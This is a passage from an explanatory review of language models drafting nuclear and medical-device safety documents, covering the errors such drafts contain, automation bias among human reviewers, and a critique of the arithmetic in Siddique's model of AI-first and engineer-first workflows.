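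The first draft still contained serious errors. One section described the fuel as highly enriched uranium, although the reactor uses low-enriched uranium. The program had retrieved general guidance for other types of reactor, much as it had for Farley's 55 psig. Even if the draft had cited that guidance, checking the sentence against the cited passage would not have caught the error. A reviewer also has to check whether the source applies to this reactor.

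Mandelli and colleagues report that they corrected all the failures by adjusting the templates and redrafting nine sections, and that no unsupported claims remained. A table in the paper lists four critical factual errors in the first draft, but the text describes two. They don't name an independent expert who checked the final version. Correcting errors that someone has already found is a much easier test than drafting correctly for a new reactor.

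### Would these checks have caught the leak rate?

The sentence check would probably have missed the incorrect figure of 10,500. It relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts and let a program measure how similar they are. The draft's sentence and the correct one both mention the containment and the leak rate, with the same unit and test pressure. They would almost certainly score far above 0.30, the threshold below which the program flags a sentence. The second model judges only flagged sentences, so it would not receive this one.

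Research on embeddings supports this concern. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns more than 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number. The models ranked the right answer first 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%, and did no better than guessing on four-digit whole numbers. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) found that 24 models, some of them recent, represent physical measurements poorly and respond largely to how the text looks. Two widely used models placed 2.5 metres closer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres.

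The search for conflicting values would catch the error if another section had the correct 5,500, but not if the wrong figure appeared only once or every section repeated it. It also compares numbers as plain text, so it reports 500 psi and 3.45 MPa as a conflict even though they are the same pressure.

The required citation is the most useful safeguard here because it leads a reviewer straight to the passage with the correct number. A person or a program still has to compare the two numbers.

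Everstar's commercial tool Gordian also requires citations. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), it turned safety documents for the same generic gas-cooled reactor into a 208-page chapter of an NRC application in about a day, which normally takes a team four to six weeks. An expert considered the result about as good as a normal first version. The comparison leaves out the time for expert review, and the Department of Energy does not name the language model behind the tool.

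Gordian flagged missing and inconsistent information in its sources, but it had trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its normal operating range. Lempia and Miller's incubator example has the same confusion, with the alarm range set equal to the comfort band. A reviewer also has to check what a number is for, because a number can match its source and be correctly cited but still be used for the wrong purpose.

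## Medical devices: drafting risk controls from device evidence

Makers of medical devices have to keep a risk management file, which links every harm they foresee to its causes and to the design features meant to prevent it. The file is mostly text, and engineers revise it after software changes, complaints and recalls, so it is an obvious place to try a language model. The standard for this work is ISO 14971, which *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices* describes as the main document on which UK and US regulators agree.

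### From an overdose to a line in the specification

A patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) pump feeds an opioid painkiller into a vein. It delivers a slow continuous flow, and the patient can press a button for an extra dose, called a bolus. Thiagarajan, Larson and colleagues apply the terms of ISO 14971 to such a pump in *Model-based Risk Analysis for an Open-Source PCA Pump*.

| Term | Meaning | PCA pump |
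|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury or damage | Cardiac arrest |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | Too much opioid |
| Hazardous situation | Someone is exposed to the hazard | The pump infuses opioid while the patient's breathing is getting worse |
| Initiating cause | The fault or event that starts the chain | Someone presses the button too often, or the pump is out of calibration |

Other industries use these words differently. The incubator's hazard, prolonged exposure of the infant to unsafe heat or cold, would be a hazardous situation under ISO 14971.

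Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Suppose that, without any safeguard, 1 infusion in 1,000 would give too much opioid to a patient who was breathing poorly, and that 1 in 100 of those patients would go into cardiac arrest. Cardiac arrest would then occur in 1 in 100,000 infusions. ISO (2019) requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but leaves the levels to them. If this manufacturer accepts one cardiac arrest in 10 million infusions, the safeguards have to make cardiac arrest 100 times rarer.

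Thiagarajan and colleagues describe three kinds of risk control. Designers can remove the source of harm, which is impossible here because the opioid is also the treatment. They can make the harm rarer or milder, for example by capping the dose over a period. Or they can detect the harm and call for help, as with a blood-oxygen sensor.

A control becomes a safety requirement when engineers write it into the design specification. *Open PCA System Requirements* (2020), a public specification from the SAnToS research group at Kansas State University, has two requirements that cap the dose. The pump must wait a prescribed minimum time between patient-requested boluses. If a bolus would exceed the hospital's limit for that drug over a set period, the pump must also refuse it, drop to a minimal flow and give a warning. An engineer can test both requirements by pressing the button repeatedly and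 measuring what comes out of the tube.

The minimal flow, which keeps the vein open, and the lowest continuous rate a doctor can prescribe are both 1 ml per hour. For a patient on that rate, reaching the limit therefore stops the extra doses but does not reduce the continuous flow. Whether this matters is a medical question, and the specification warns that no physician has reviewed it and that nobody should build a real pump from it. Each of the three requirements involved is clear and testable on its own, so a reviewer would notice the problem only by comparing them.

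In its 2014 guidance on infusion pumps, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that manufacturers trace every hazardous situation to at least one control. It also recommends a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete, because tracing can't reveal a situation that nobody listed. The guidance lists example hazards and their causes in eight tables, and advises manufacturers to search complaints, recalls and reports on similar pumps for more.

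### Rules without numbers

A language model can often write the general form of a control from its training text alone, but supplying the right number is harder. Sivasothy, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for generating rules, yay or nay?*, tested this on a system for monitoring COVID-19 patients remotely. Clinicians had written its 41 rule sets by hand. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times each, for rules to sort patients into green, amber and red. The prompt contained one worked example, about financial fraud, and no medical documents.

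Each of the models' answers had only two to four rule sets, compared with the clinicians' 41. This comparison probably makes the models look worse than they were, because a request for three colours suggests about three rule sets, and 25 of the clinicians' rule sets were for scoring. The missing measurements are more serious. The clinicians' rules used 15 kinds of patient information, GPT-4's used 8 and GPT-3.5's used 5. GPT-4 left out breathing rate and heart rate, and GPT-3.5 left out oxygen saturation.

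Sivasothy and colleagues conclude that the models could not generate a threshold for each rule. Their counts show that the models gave some thresholds, but these often differed from the clinicians'. For GPT-4, they recorded 7 matches with the clinicians' rules, 16 wrong thresholds, 18 wrong operators and 43 extra conditions.

A rule that alerts a nurse when a patient's oxygen is "low" has the same fault as the incubator's "high temperature" alarm, because nobody can test it without a specific limit. Choosing that limit also takes most of the medical judgment, since a limit that is too low misses sick patients and one that is too high calls nurses to healthy patients until they start ignoring the alerts.

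The same applies to the pump. The Kansas specification gives an example of 1 mg on request, at most every six minutes, which allows 10 mg an hour. A four-minute interval would allow 15 mg an hour.

A requirement can leave out a number if it says where that number is defined. The incubator alarm requirement refers to an Upper Alarm Temperature, and the pump requirement refers to a "prescribed" minimum time, which a physician sets. But the Kansas specification also states that "The PCA pump shall detect downstream occlusion", meaning a blockage between the pump and the patient, without giving a time or pressure. The FDA recommends that manufacturers compare their pump's time to occlusion alarm with that of a pump already on the market, so someone has to set that time.

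The right time limit for the alarm depends on the flow rate. Suppose the blocked tubing can take in 0.5 ml before the pressure sets off the alarm. The alarm would then sound after 3 minutes at 10 ml per hour, the pump's highest continuous rate, but after half an hour at 1 ml per hour. If a model wrote "within 5 minutes", the requirement would sound reasonable, but this pump could not meet it at its lowest rate.

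GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, and their results are little evidence of how current models would do on the same task. Newer models are better at copying a limit from their documents, as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with the leak rate at DOME. The clinicians' thresholds were not in the prompt, so a fair repeat would have to test whether a model can propose them or, better, request them.

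*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test on a pump. Five models from 2024 and 2025 carried out an STPA of an infusion pump and two other systems. A program then checked the models' safety requirements and flagged vague words such as "adequate" and "timely" as errors. This check finds some missing numbers, but it would pass "within 5 minutes" whether or not that limit was right.

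### Attaching the evidence to each candidate

The right occlusion limit may already be in a company's test reports, complaint files or earlier risk analyses, which a public model was not trained on. In *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for drafting from such documents. They reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, of which 38 relied mainly on prompts, 26 discussed ideas without fully implementing them, and 15 relied mainly on retrieval from documents. They cite only three papers that deal directly with medical devices.

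In one framework, the manufacturer first collects the device's documents and stores each with its version and date. The team defines the function to be analysed, the intended use and the method. A program retrieves relevant passages with their identifiers, and a model writes candidate items from them. Automatic checks then look for duplicates, contradictions, weak sources and disagreement between models. A qualified expert then decides on each item.

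The researchers call the result a source-linked safety item. Their example concerns a software change that affects the pump's occlusion alarm. Its main fields, slightly shortened, are:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Source evidence | The software requirement for alarm timing, an earlier failure analysis, a test of the alarm delay, a complaint about a late response |
| Generated statement | A delayed occlusion alarm may lead to continued under-infusion without timely clinical response |
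| Rationale | The changed detection threshold may delay the alarm at low flow |
| Assumption | Staff rely on the alarm as the main sign of a blockage |
| Uncertainty flags | Check the sources for low flow; possible duplicate of an existing hazard |
| Reviewer's decision | Edit, and merge with the existing hazardous situation |
| Reviewer's justification | The timing change adds a new cause and affects a test |

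The assumption may be the most useful field, because a nurse can confirm or deny it in a minute. The item is still only a hazardous situation, and anyone who turned it into a requirement would have to put a number on "timely". It also covers only one direction of harm and omits the bolus mentioned in the FDA's tables, which can follow an occlusion when the blockage clears and the drug built up in the tubing reaches the patient all at once.

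Links to sources help less when the sources conflict. In one place, the Kansas specification has the pump sound an alarm when a patient's bolus has run too fast for 10 seconds, and in another, for 1 minute. A model could cite either passage correctly. The framework's checks are meant to flag such conflicts, but someone who knows how much opioid the pump could deliver in a minute has to choose between the two periods.

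The framework is still a proposal, which Gangopadhyay and colleagues plan to build and test in a project called MedSafe. They would test it on at least two devices, one of them similar to a pump's alarm system, using unpublished material that a model is unlikely to have seen in training. The test would compare a plain prompt, a prompt with retrieved documents, and the full framework. Experts would write reference analyses, and the researchers would measure how many of the experts' items each version found, how many of its claims had no support, and how long the review took. The researchers say they would not call the framework a success if it only listed more hazards.

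The engineer makes every safety decision. The model may suggest severity and probability scores, but the engineer has to treat them as candidates too. For important decisions, the engineer also records a reason, which makes it harder to approve text without reading it. A drug manufacturer received an FDA warning letter over AI-written specifications it had approved unread.

The reviewer can accept, reject, edit, merge or split an item, but, as at the fuel plant, none of these decisions adds anything the model failed to propose. The researchers want the framework to support a systematic search for rare hazards, but they don't specify how the expert should search independently of the model's list.

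The tool that Tetteh and colleagues built makes the model consider all four ways each command could be unsafe. But the model also generates the list of commands, and any command it leaves out gets no entries. On average over the three systems, Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183 unsafe control actions and GPT-4o produced 45. An engineer who reviewed only GPT-4o's 45 couldn't tell that another model had produced four times as many, though the counts don't show how many of the 183 were correct.

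### Failures that the experts had not listed

In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) used models specifically to look for gaps in an expert list for the Radiation Planning Assistant. This web-based software from MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas outlines tumours and organs on a patient's scan (contouring) and plans the radiation treatment.

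In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a device or process step by step and asks how each part could fail. It scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number, which can reach 1,000. A team might score a silent failure of the pump's occlusion sensor 7 for severity, 2 for frequency and 8 for difficulty of detection, which gives 112.

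Experts had listed 290 possible failures of the planning software in an earlier analysis. For the new study, medical physicists, software developers and quality engineers, all with at least three years' experience with the software, each chose a model and questioned it in their own way. They used ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two models with downloadable weights, phi4-reasoning and gpt-oss-120B. Some added the user manual to the prompt.

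The models proposed 190 failures. The team discarded 44 as vague, implausible or irrelevant and removed 67 duplicates, which left 79. It then scored these by consensus without looking at the models' own scores. Only three exceeded 125, the threshold for high risk in the earlier study, and all three were about people's responsibilities:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
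| A user skips the quality checks, believing they are already done | 8 | 5 | 9 | 360 |
| Staff silently leave responsibility to others | 8 | 4 | 8 | 256 |
| Nobody has the job of checking the contours | 6 | 4 | 8 | 192 |

Two groups of users in South Africa reviewed the ten highest-scoring failures. They considered several plausible, particularly those about responsibility, but said their clinics already had safeguards against these.

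Whether the top failure is new depends on how finely one divides the list. The earlier analysis already contained "necessary physics QA [quality assurance] not performed". Nair and colleagues treat the new entry as distinct because it comes from confusion about roles, while the earlier one came from too much trust in the automated plan. But in their description of the new failure, the user trusts the software too, assuming it has done the checks. The team also rejected "hesitation to raise concerns or ask questions" as not meaningful, although it is close to the silent deferral that ranked second.

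The models' scores were of little use. Their average risk priority number was 110, against 36 from the experts, mostly because they rated failures as more severe and harder to detect. Part of the difference arose because the team kept the higher-scoring version of each duplicate. The order of the failures is a better test. Nair and colleagues report a concordance index of 0.53 between the two rankings and call this modest agreement, but random ordering would give 0.5. An engineer with time for only 20 of the 79 failures could not rely on a model to choose them. The car hazards in *SAFARI* led to the same conclusion about risk ratings.

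The study shows that models can fill gaps in an expert list, but it doesn't show what the models missed. The team removed failures that the earlier analyses had already found and did not report how many of the 290 the models had rediscovered. That number would have given a measure of recall with little extra work. The experts also didn't spend the same time searching without a model, so they might have found some of the 79 on their own.

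Nair and colleagues listed the failures but left writing the controls for later. They suggest more training in who is responsible for what. For the unassigned contour check, a designer could also write a requirement, such as that the software shall not release a plan until a named person has approved the contours. Users may still approve without looking, and faulty AI advice has misled even physicians, but an approval step at least makes clear who is responsible for the check.

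### Starting from incidents

Another way to find missing hazards is to start from past incidents. Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, o3 and Grok 3 descriptions of 19 real radiotherapy incidents and asked for root causes, lessons and corrective actions. Experts judged whether the proposed causes were right, and the researchers also measured recall and invented content. This is a fairer test of omissions than most because someone has investigated the causes of each incident, but it covers only failures that happened and were reported.

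*An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* (Sarchosoglou, Genitsarios and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that combines a database of failures from many published FMEA studies with a language model that answers questions about risk analysis. Hospitals can add their own failures to the database. Radiotherapy staff in several countries found the toolkit easy to use and useful, but the researchers have not yet tested whether it improves their risk analyses. After testing the assistant themselves, the researchers called for stronger safeguards against hallucination.

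For an infusion pump, a manufacturer could run a similar search over the complaints and recall databases that the FDA's guidance recommends. A program could match each reported event to the entries in the finished risk file and list the events that match nothing. The list would show an engineer possible omissions and would not depend on which hazards the model had proposed.

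## What human reviewers miss when a machine drafts first

Searching incident records is more necessary because engineers who read a model's list may not notice what is missing from it. Experiments with pilots, doctors and other professionals suggest that people often miss such omissions, and the usual explanation is automation bias.

### Wrong advice, missing advice and first impressions

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes the best-known experiment, from 1992, in which Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist with instructions to shut down the wrong engine. Although the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist, 75% of the pilots shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. Automation therefore accounts for about 50 of the 75 percentage points, and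 the rest is error that pilots make anyway.

Shutting down the wrong engine is an error of commission, in which someone follows a wrong cue despite contradictory information. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot who doesn't correct a drift in altitude because the autopilot raised no alert, even though the altimeter shows the drift. An engineer makes an error of commission by accepting DOME's leak limit of 10,500, and an error of omission by approving an incubator's alarm list without a power-failure alarm because the model didn't propose one.

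Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence against the machine's output, so missing a hazard that no document or colleague could have revealed does not qualify. In the weak form of the bias, people never look at the contrary evidence, and in the strong form they look at it and follow the machine anyway. Linking each candidate requirement to its source should help against the weak form because it makes the source easy to check. It may do little for an engineer who reads the source and still trusts the model.

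Anchoring is a related effect, in which people stay too close to the first suggestion they see. For the braking car at the junction, a model rated controllability C3 and the engineers rated it C1. An engineer who sees the C3 first may settle on C2 as a compromise. The event then gets ASIL C, one level too high, and the record shows that a human corrected the model's rating. If the model's rating had been too low, the same kind of compromise would have left the requirement too weak.

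Experience only partly protects against oversights. In a 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

### Checking figures that an AI had extracted

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured how often people catch a wrong figure when the evidence is in front of them. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through a website for paid online tasks. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a figure above it, attributed to an AI, and the person had to say whether it was correct. The researchers wrote the figures themselves, basing the errors on the kinds of mistake that language models had made in earlier work.

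The experiment randomly varied three things. Half of the participants had to correct any figure they marked wrong, while the others only had to flag it. Half saw three correct figures from the AI first, while the others saw three wrong ones. Half could win a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. The scores cover the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

The bonus and the early impression made no meaningful difference, but people who had to type a correction flagged fewer figures and missed more errors. They also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though this gap disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. In safety work, the missed errors matter more than the false alarms.

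Most tools for reviewing requirements make it easier to accept a candidate than to reject or rewrite it. A company that asked engineers for a reason only when they rejected a candidate would push them further towards acceptance. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group judge the suggestions and another correct those the first group flags.

The strongest predictor of performance was the participants' attitude to AI, which about 1,200 of them had described in a survey a week earlier. Sceptics caught more errors than people who liked automation. This matters for the evidence on requirements tools, because the people who review the output are often the tool's developers or volunteers who wanted to try it.

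What kind of error it was mattered even more.

| Kind of error | Share caught | Comparable error in a safety document |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-up digits or an invented value | 82% | A leak limit of 10,500 instead of 5,500 |
| Real value from the wrong year or category | about 77% | A standard design's 55 psig in place of Farley's 54 |
| Value that breaks the rules for what counts | 31% | A normal operating range given as a safety limit |

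The participants had the source table on the same screen and still missed 18% of the simplest errors. A reviewer at DOME would first have had to find the right document. But the participants were not specialists, and engineers would probably do much better on the errors in the bottom row, which require subject knowledge. Engineers also have more at stake than someone earning £1.95, but they may not have more time. Participants spent an average of 48 seconds checking one number in each of the last seven tables. At the French fuel plant, the engineer had at most about 77 seconds for each item, and one item contained about six requirements.

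Every participant saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many errors they would have made without one. It also didn't test whether they would notice omissions, because they always had a figure to judge.

### Physicians with faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

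Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with partly faulty advice scored 73.3%. The two groups put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases. These averages include the three cases in which everyone's advice was sound. If the two groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about twice as large, or some 29 points for the top diagnosis. The averages also include physicians who didn't look at the advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

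The trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group that worked without advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) included such a group. All 50 physicians had the usual reference sources, and some also had GPT-4. According to the summary in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points above the physicians who did not have it, so the physicians who did have it must have ignored a lot of good advice. People can therefore reject sound suggestions as well as follow bad ones, and the same reviewer may do both.

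Radiologists also followed wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

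Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot on 100 hospital admissions in which a generative AI tool drafted summaries of each patient's stay. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of these drafts than of physician-written summaries, but senior doctors then found more mistakes in the AI's drafts. Light editing is therefore poor evidence that a draft was good, and so are high acceptance rates when engineers review candidate requirements.

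As with the physicians, professional training and even a course on the weaknesses of AI probably won't reliably stop safety engineers from accepting a plausible wrong item. The size of the effect will probably differ, though. It could be smaller because the physicians worked alone on short cases, while a hazard analysis takes a team days or months and an independent assessor may read it afterwards. It could also be larger, because later tests usually show whether a diagnosis was right, while engineers may not learn for years that their hazard list was wrong.

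In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy on 72 physicians who received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, along with a traffic light and accuracy rating for each recommendation. The researchers calculated the signals for each recommendation from the judgments of three other models. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the estimate is uncertain (1.4 to 13.9). A requirements tool could rate candidates this way, which would help reviewers with wrong requirements but not with missing ones.

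### Reviewers of requirements, code and lists

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which safety engineers review a machine's hazard list while a comparable group works without one. *Adapt the Object to the Subject* (2026) describes the same gap for requirements in general. Studies usually compare requirements written by models with those written by people, or feed the generated requirements to another program, without testing how people work with them.

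*Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. In May 2025, 34 computer engineering students in Florence inspected two sets of about 40 requirements for simple video games, one with the help of ChatGPT (GPT-4o or GPT-4.1) and one without. They looked for nine kinds of warning sign, including vague pronouns, weak verbs and contradictory numbers. With ChatGPT, they took about as long and scored about 8% lower on finding problems, but were equally good at judging which of the problems they had found were harmful.

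The evidence of harm is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The uncertainty ranges for the two conditions overlap. Students who started without ChatGPT improved by about 12% in their second session, against about 7% for those who started with it, and Broccia and colleagues conclude that early use of ChatGPT slows learning. But the group that improved more had ChatGPT in the second session, while the other group no longer did. With only two groups and two sessions, the data can't cleanly separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the order. The safest conclusion is that ChatGPT didn't help these beginners and saved them no time. People had also written the requirements, so the experiment tested ChatGPT as a second reader rather than as the first writer.

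In a more realistic version of the task, described in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs, sometimes starting from a review that a language model had written. They considered most of the model's comments valid, but they focused on the places it had pointed to at the expense of searching the rest of the code. Developers who started from the model's review found more of the minor problems than those who worked without it, but not more of the serious ones.

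Developers may still like this arrangement. In a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, reported in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), they generally preferred getting the model's review first to asking for help when they needed it, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Telling reviewers that a machine wrote something may not make them more attentive. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) compared how people read the same code with and without a label attributing it to a fictional AI tool. As its title indicates, people spent more time on the labelled code but did not scrutinize it more closely.

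The best evidence on omissions comes from policy research. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to list the topics in long interviews about AI policy in India, a task similar to listing hazards from a system description. Two started from a list of 22 topics generated by a January 2024 version of GPT-4 and ended up with 12 and 14, while the two without it found 14 and 21. The experts given the list mostly merged or deleted its topics and seldom added their own.

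All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which were missing from GPT-4's list. One of the five was policing and surveillance, which the experts firmly defended although little of the text discussed it. A dangerous hazard can be mentioned just as rarely in a project's documents. With two people per group, the counts are weak evidence by themselves, but the experts' behaviour matches that of the programmers.

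In a second task, the same experts assigned topics to paragraphs, with and without GPT-4's suggestions. With the suggestions, they worked at 225 words per minute instead of 96, and their agreement with the model rose from 0.44 to 0.72 on the scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 found 58% of the labels that experts chose on their own, but 80% of those they chose after seeing its suggestions. Using a corrected draft as the answer key will therefore overrate the model that wrote the draft.

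A tool can prompt reviewers to look for gaps. The hazard analysis tool by Tetteh and colleagues instructs its model to ask the engineer after each list whether anything is missing, and to name areas where it may have overlooked hazards. This is better than offering only an "accept" button, but the engineer has already read the list by then, and the model chooses which areas to mention.

### Siddique's four arrangements

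Siddique calls this effect the competence shadow. A draft reflects what the AI knows, and an engineer who reads it first tends to think within its limits. Siddique models this mathematically and compares four ways of dividing the work, measuring the share of all safety issues that end up in the final analysis. In the model, an unaided engineer finds 85% of them and an AI working alone finds 65%.

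| Arrangement | How it works | Siddique's result |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | The AI drafts and the engineer reviews | 0.68 |
| Independent | Engineers and AI work separately, then a lead analyst merges the lists | 0.88 |
| Clerical | The engineer does the analysis, and the AI formats, fills in templates and looks up standards | 0.84 |
| Engineer first | The engineer finishes a list, then asks the AI for gaps | 0.90 |

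In the AI-first arrangement, four factors reduce the engineer's chance of finding something that the AI missed:

- The draft's categories hide some kinds of failure, which leaves 0.8 of them in view.
- Checking the draft takes 70% of the engineer's effort, which leaves 0.3 for searching.
- Engineers drop some of their own findings because the AI didn't list them, and keep 0.7.
- Managers shorten the schedule because the AI is fast, which leaves 0.6 of the time.

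Multiplying these by the engineer's normal 0.85 gives the chance of finding any one missing issue, and the total is

0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85) = 0.68.

Suppose a system has 100 hazards. The AI lists 65, and the engineer reviewing the list adds about 3 of the 35 missing hazards, for a total of about 68. Working alone with enough time, the same engineer would have found 85.

Siddique states that the four factors are plausible illustrations, not measurements. The evidence for them comes from other work, such as a field experiment in which AI lowered consultants' performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond its ability. This supports the direction of the effect but not the numbers. The factor of 0.3 is probably too low, because it assumes that someone who searches for 30% of the time finds 30% as much, and the first hours of a search usually turn up the most. Without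 this factor, the total is 0.75.

The formula also assumes that the engineer keeps every correct item in the AI's draft. Wrong items don't affect the score, so a draft with 65 real hazards and 200 false ones would score the same as a draft with only the 65 real ones.

### Checking the arithmetic

Some of the published results don't follow from the formulas. Siddique puts the break-even point, the score at which an AI draft no longer makes the analysis worse, at 0.74. The formula gives

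(0.85 − 0.086) / (1 − 0.086) = 0.84,

where 0.086 is the engineer's chance of finding a missing issue. An AI that scored 0.74 would bring the total to only 0.76. The correct figure strengthens Siddique's warning, because it means that the AI has to be almost as good as the engineer.

The 0.88 for independent work is for three engineers and an AI, while the baseline of 0.85 is for one engineer. For one engineer and an AI, the formula gives 0.84, slightly less than the engineer alone. That can't be right, because adding the AI's list to the engineer's removes nothing from it. The error arises because Siddique assumes more overlap between the blind spots of people and AI than is possible for an engineer who misses only 15% of issues. The true result for one engineer and an AI is at least 0.85. It would be 0.95 if their misses were statistically independent, because only 0.15 × 0.35 of the issues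 would escape both.

In the engineer-first arrangement, the AI adds some of the 15% that the engineer missed. The formula assumes that the engineer's list partly anchors the AI (a factor of 0.7) and that the engineer accepts 70% of its valid suggestions:

0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.90.

Siddique writes that time pressure also applies to the engineer's initial analysis here, but the formula leaves it out. With 85% of the normal time, which Siddique considers typical for independent work, the result falls to 0.81. With 60%, it falls to 0.67, slightly worse than the AI-first result.

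The 0.84 for the clerical arrangement depends on the assumption that the AI rarely does analysis. But clerical work easily becomes analysis, since even rewording the incubator's "high temperature" alarm means choosing a number.

### The same number of hours

A reasonable reply to Siddique is that a company with a tight deadline is choosing between a reviewed AI draft and whatever its engineers can write unaided in the same few days, and the reviewed draft may well be better. In Siddique's comparison, the engineer working without AI scores 0.85 with all the time the job needs, while the engineer reviewing an AI draft scores 0.68 with 40% less time. Even if the draft had no effect on the reviewer's thinking, the lost time alone would reduce the AI-first score to 0.83, so it would still seem worse than no AI.

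The comparison changes when everyone has the same hours:

| Share of normal time | Unaided engineer | AI first | Engineer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 85% | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

On Siddique's assumptions, letting the AI draft first beats an unaided engineer who has less than about 81% of the normal time. The score the AI needs to break even drops from 0.84 against an unhurried engineer to 0.46 when both have 60% of the time. So the reply is right for badly rushed projects with a decent model. It is a weaker argument for letting the AI go first, because having the engineer go first works better as long as the engineer keeps more than about 63% of the normal time. The table also probably understates the unaided and engineer-first results under time pressure, since it assumes that 60% of the hours yield 60% of the findings.

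Some evidence supports the reply. In *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering*, Hymel and Johnson (2025) gave a language model and a human expert limited time to write requirements for a software system. Evaluators rated the model's version as better aligned with what was wanted, and it tended to be about 10% more complete. The study comes from Crowdbotics, a software company, and covers ordinary software, for which a model has seen many examples in training. Raeisdanaei and colleagues add that engineers are biased too, because they tend to look for confirmation of what they already believe. This has led them to miss many failures in safety analyses, and a model's list can draw their attention to other possibilities.

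That argument works just as well if the engineer writes a list first, as the experts on the radiotherapy planning software did before Nair and colleagues used models to look for gaps.

An experiment could settle much of this. It would need a system that no model has seen in training, a list of its hazards that several experts had compiled slowly, and engineers assigned at random to work unaided, with the AI drafting first, or with the engineer drafting first. Each group should have the same amount of time, and the experiment should test both a short and a generous deadline. The researchers would count omissions and accepted wrong items separately. Siddique also asks for studies that measure how engineers divide their time between checking and searching, and how many of their own findings they keep.

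A company could more easily measure the most uncertain number, the share of hazards missing from an AI's draft that reviewers restore. It could delete a third of the hazards from a finished analysis, present the rest to engineers from another project as an AI's draft, and count how many of the deleted hazards they put back. On Siddique's assumptions, they would restore about 9%. If an AI finds 65% of the hazards, reviewers would have to restore 57% of the missing ones to match an engineer working alone without time pressure.

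## A drug manufacturer that used AI-written specifications without review

The FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter of 2 April, describes how the company, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, put AI-written documents into use without the required review. Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) notes that the agency's earlier warning letters on AI dealt with whether a company's AI product counted as a medical device. This time the FDA objected to how a manufacturer had used AI to write its own documents.

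FDA investigators inspected the factory for three days in October 2025. The owner told them that the firm had used AI agents to write product specifications (the tests a product must pass and the limits it must meet), procedures, and master production or control records (the instructions for making and checking each batch) to comply with FDA rules. A limit on microbes in a drug specification serves the same purpose as a safety requirement in an engineered system.

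The FDA redacted what is probably the AI product's name, so outside readers cannot tell which model wrote the documents or how old it was.

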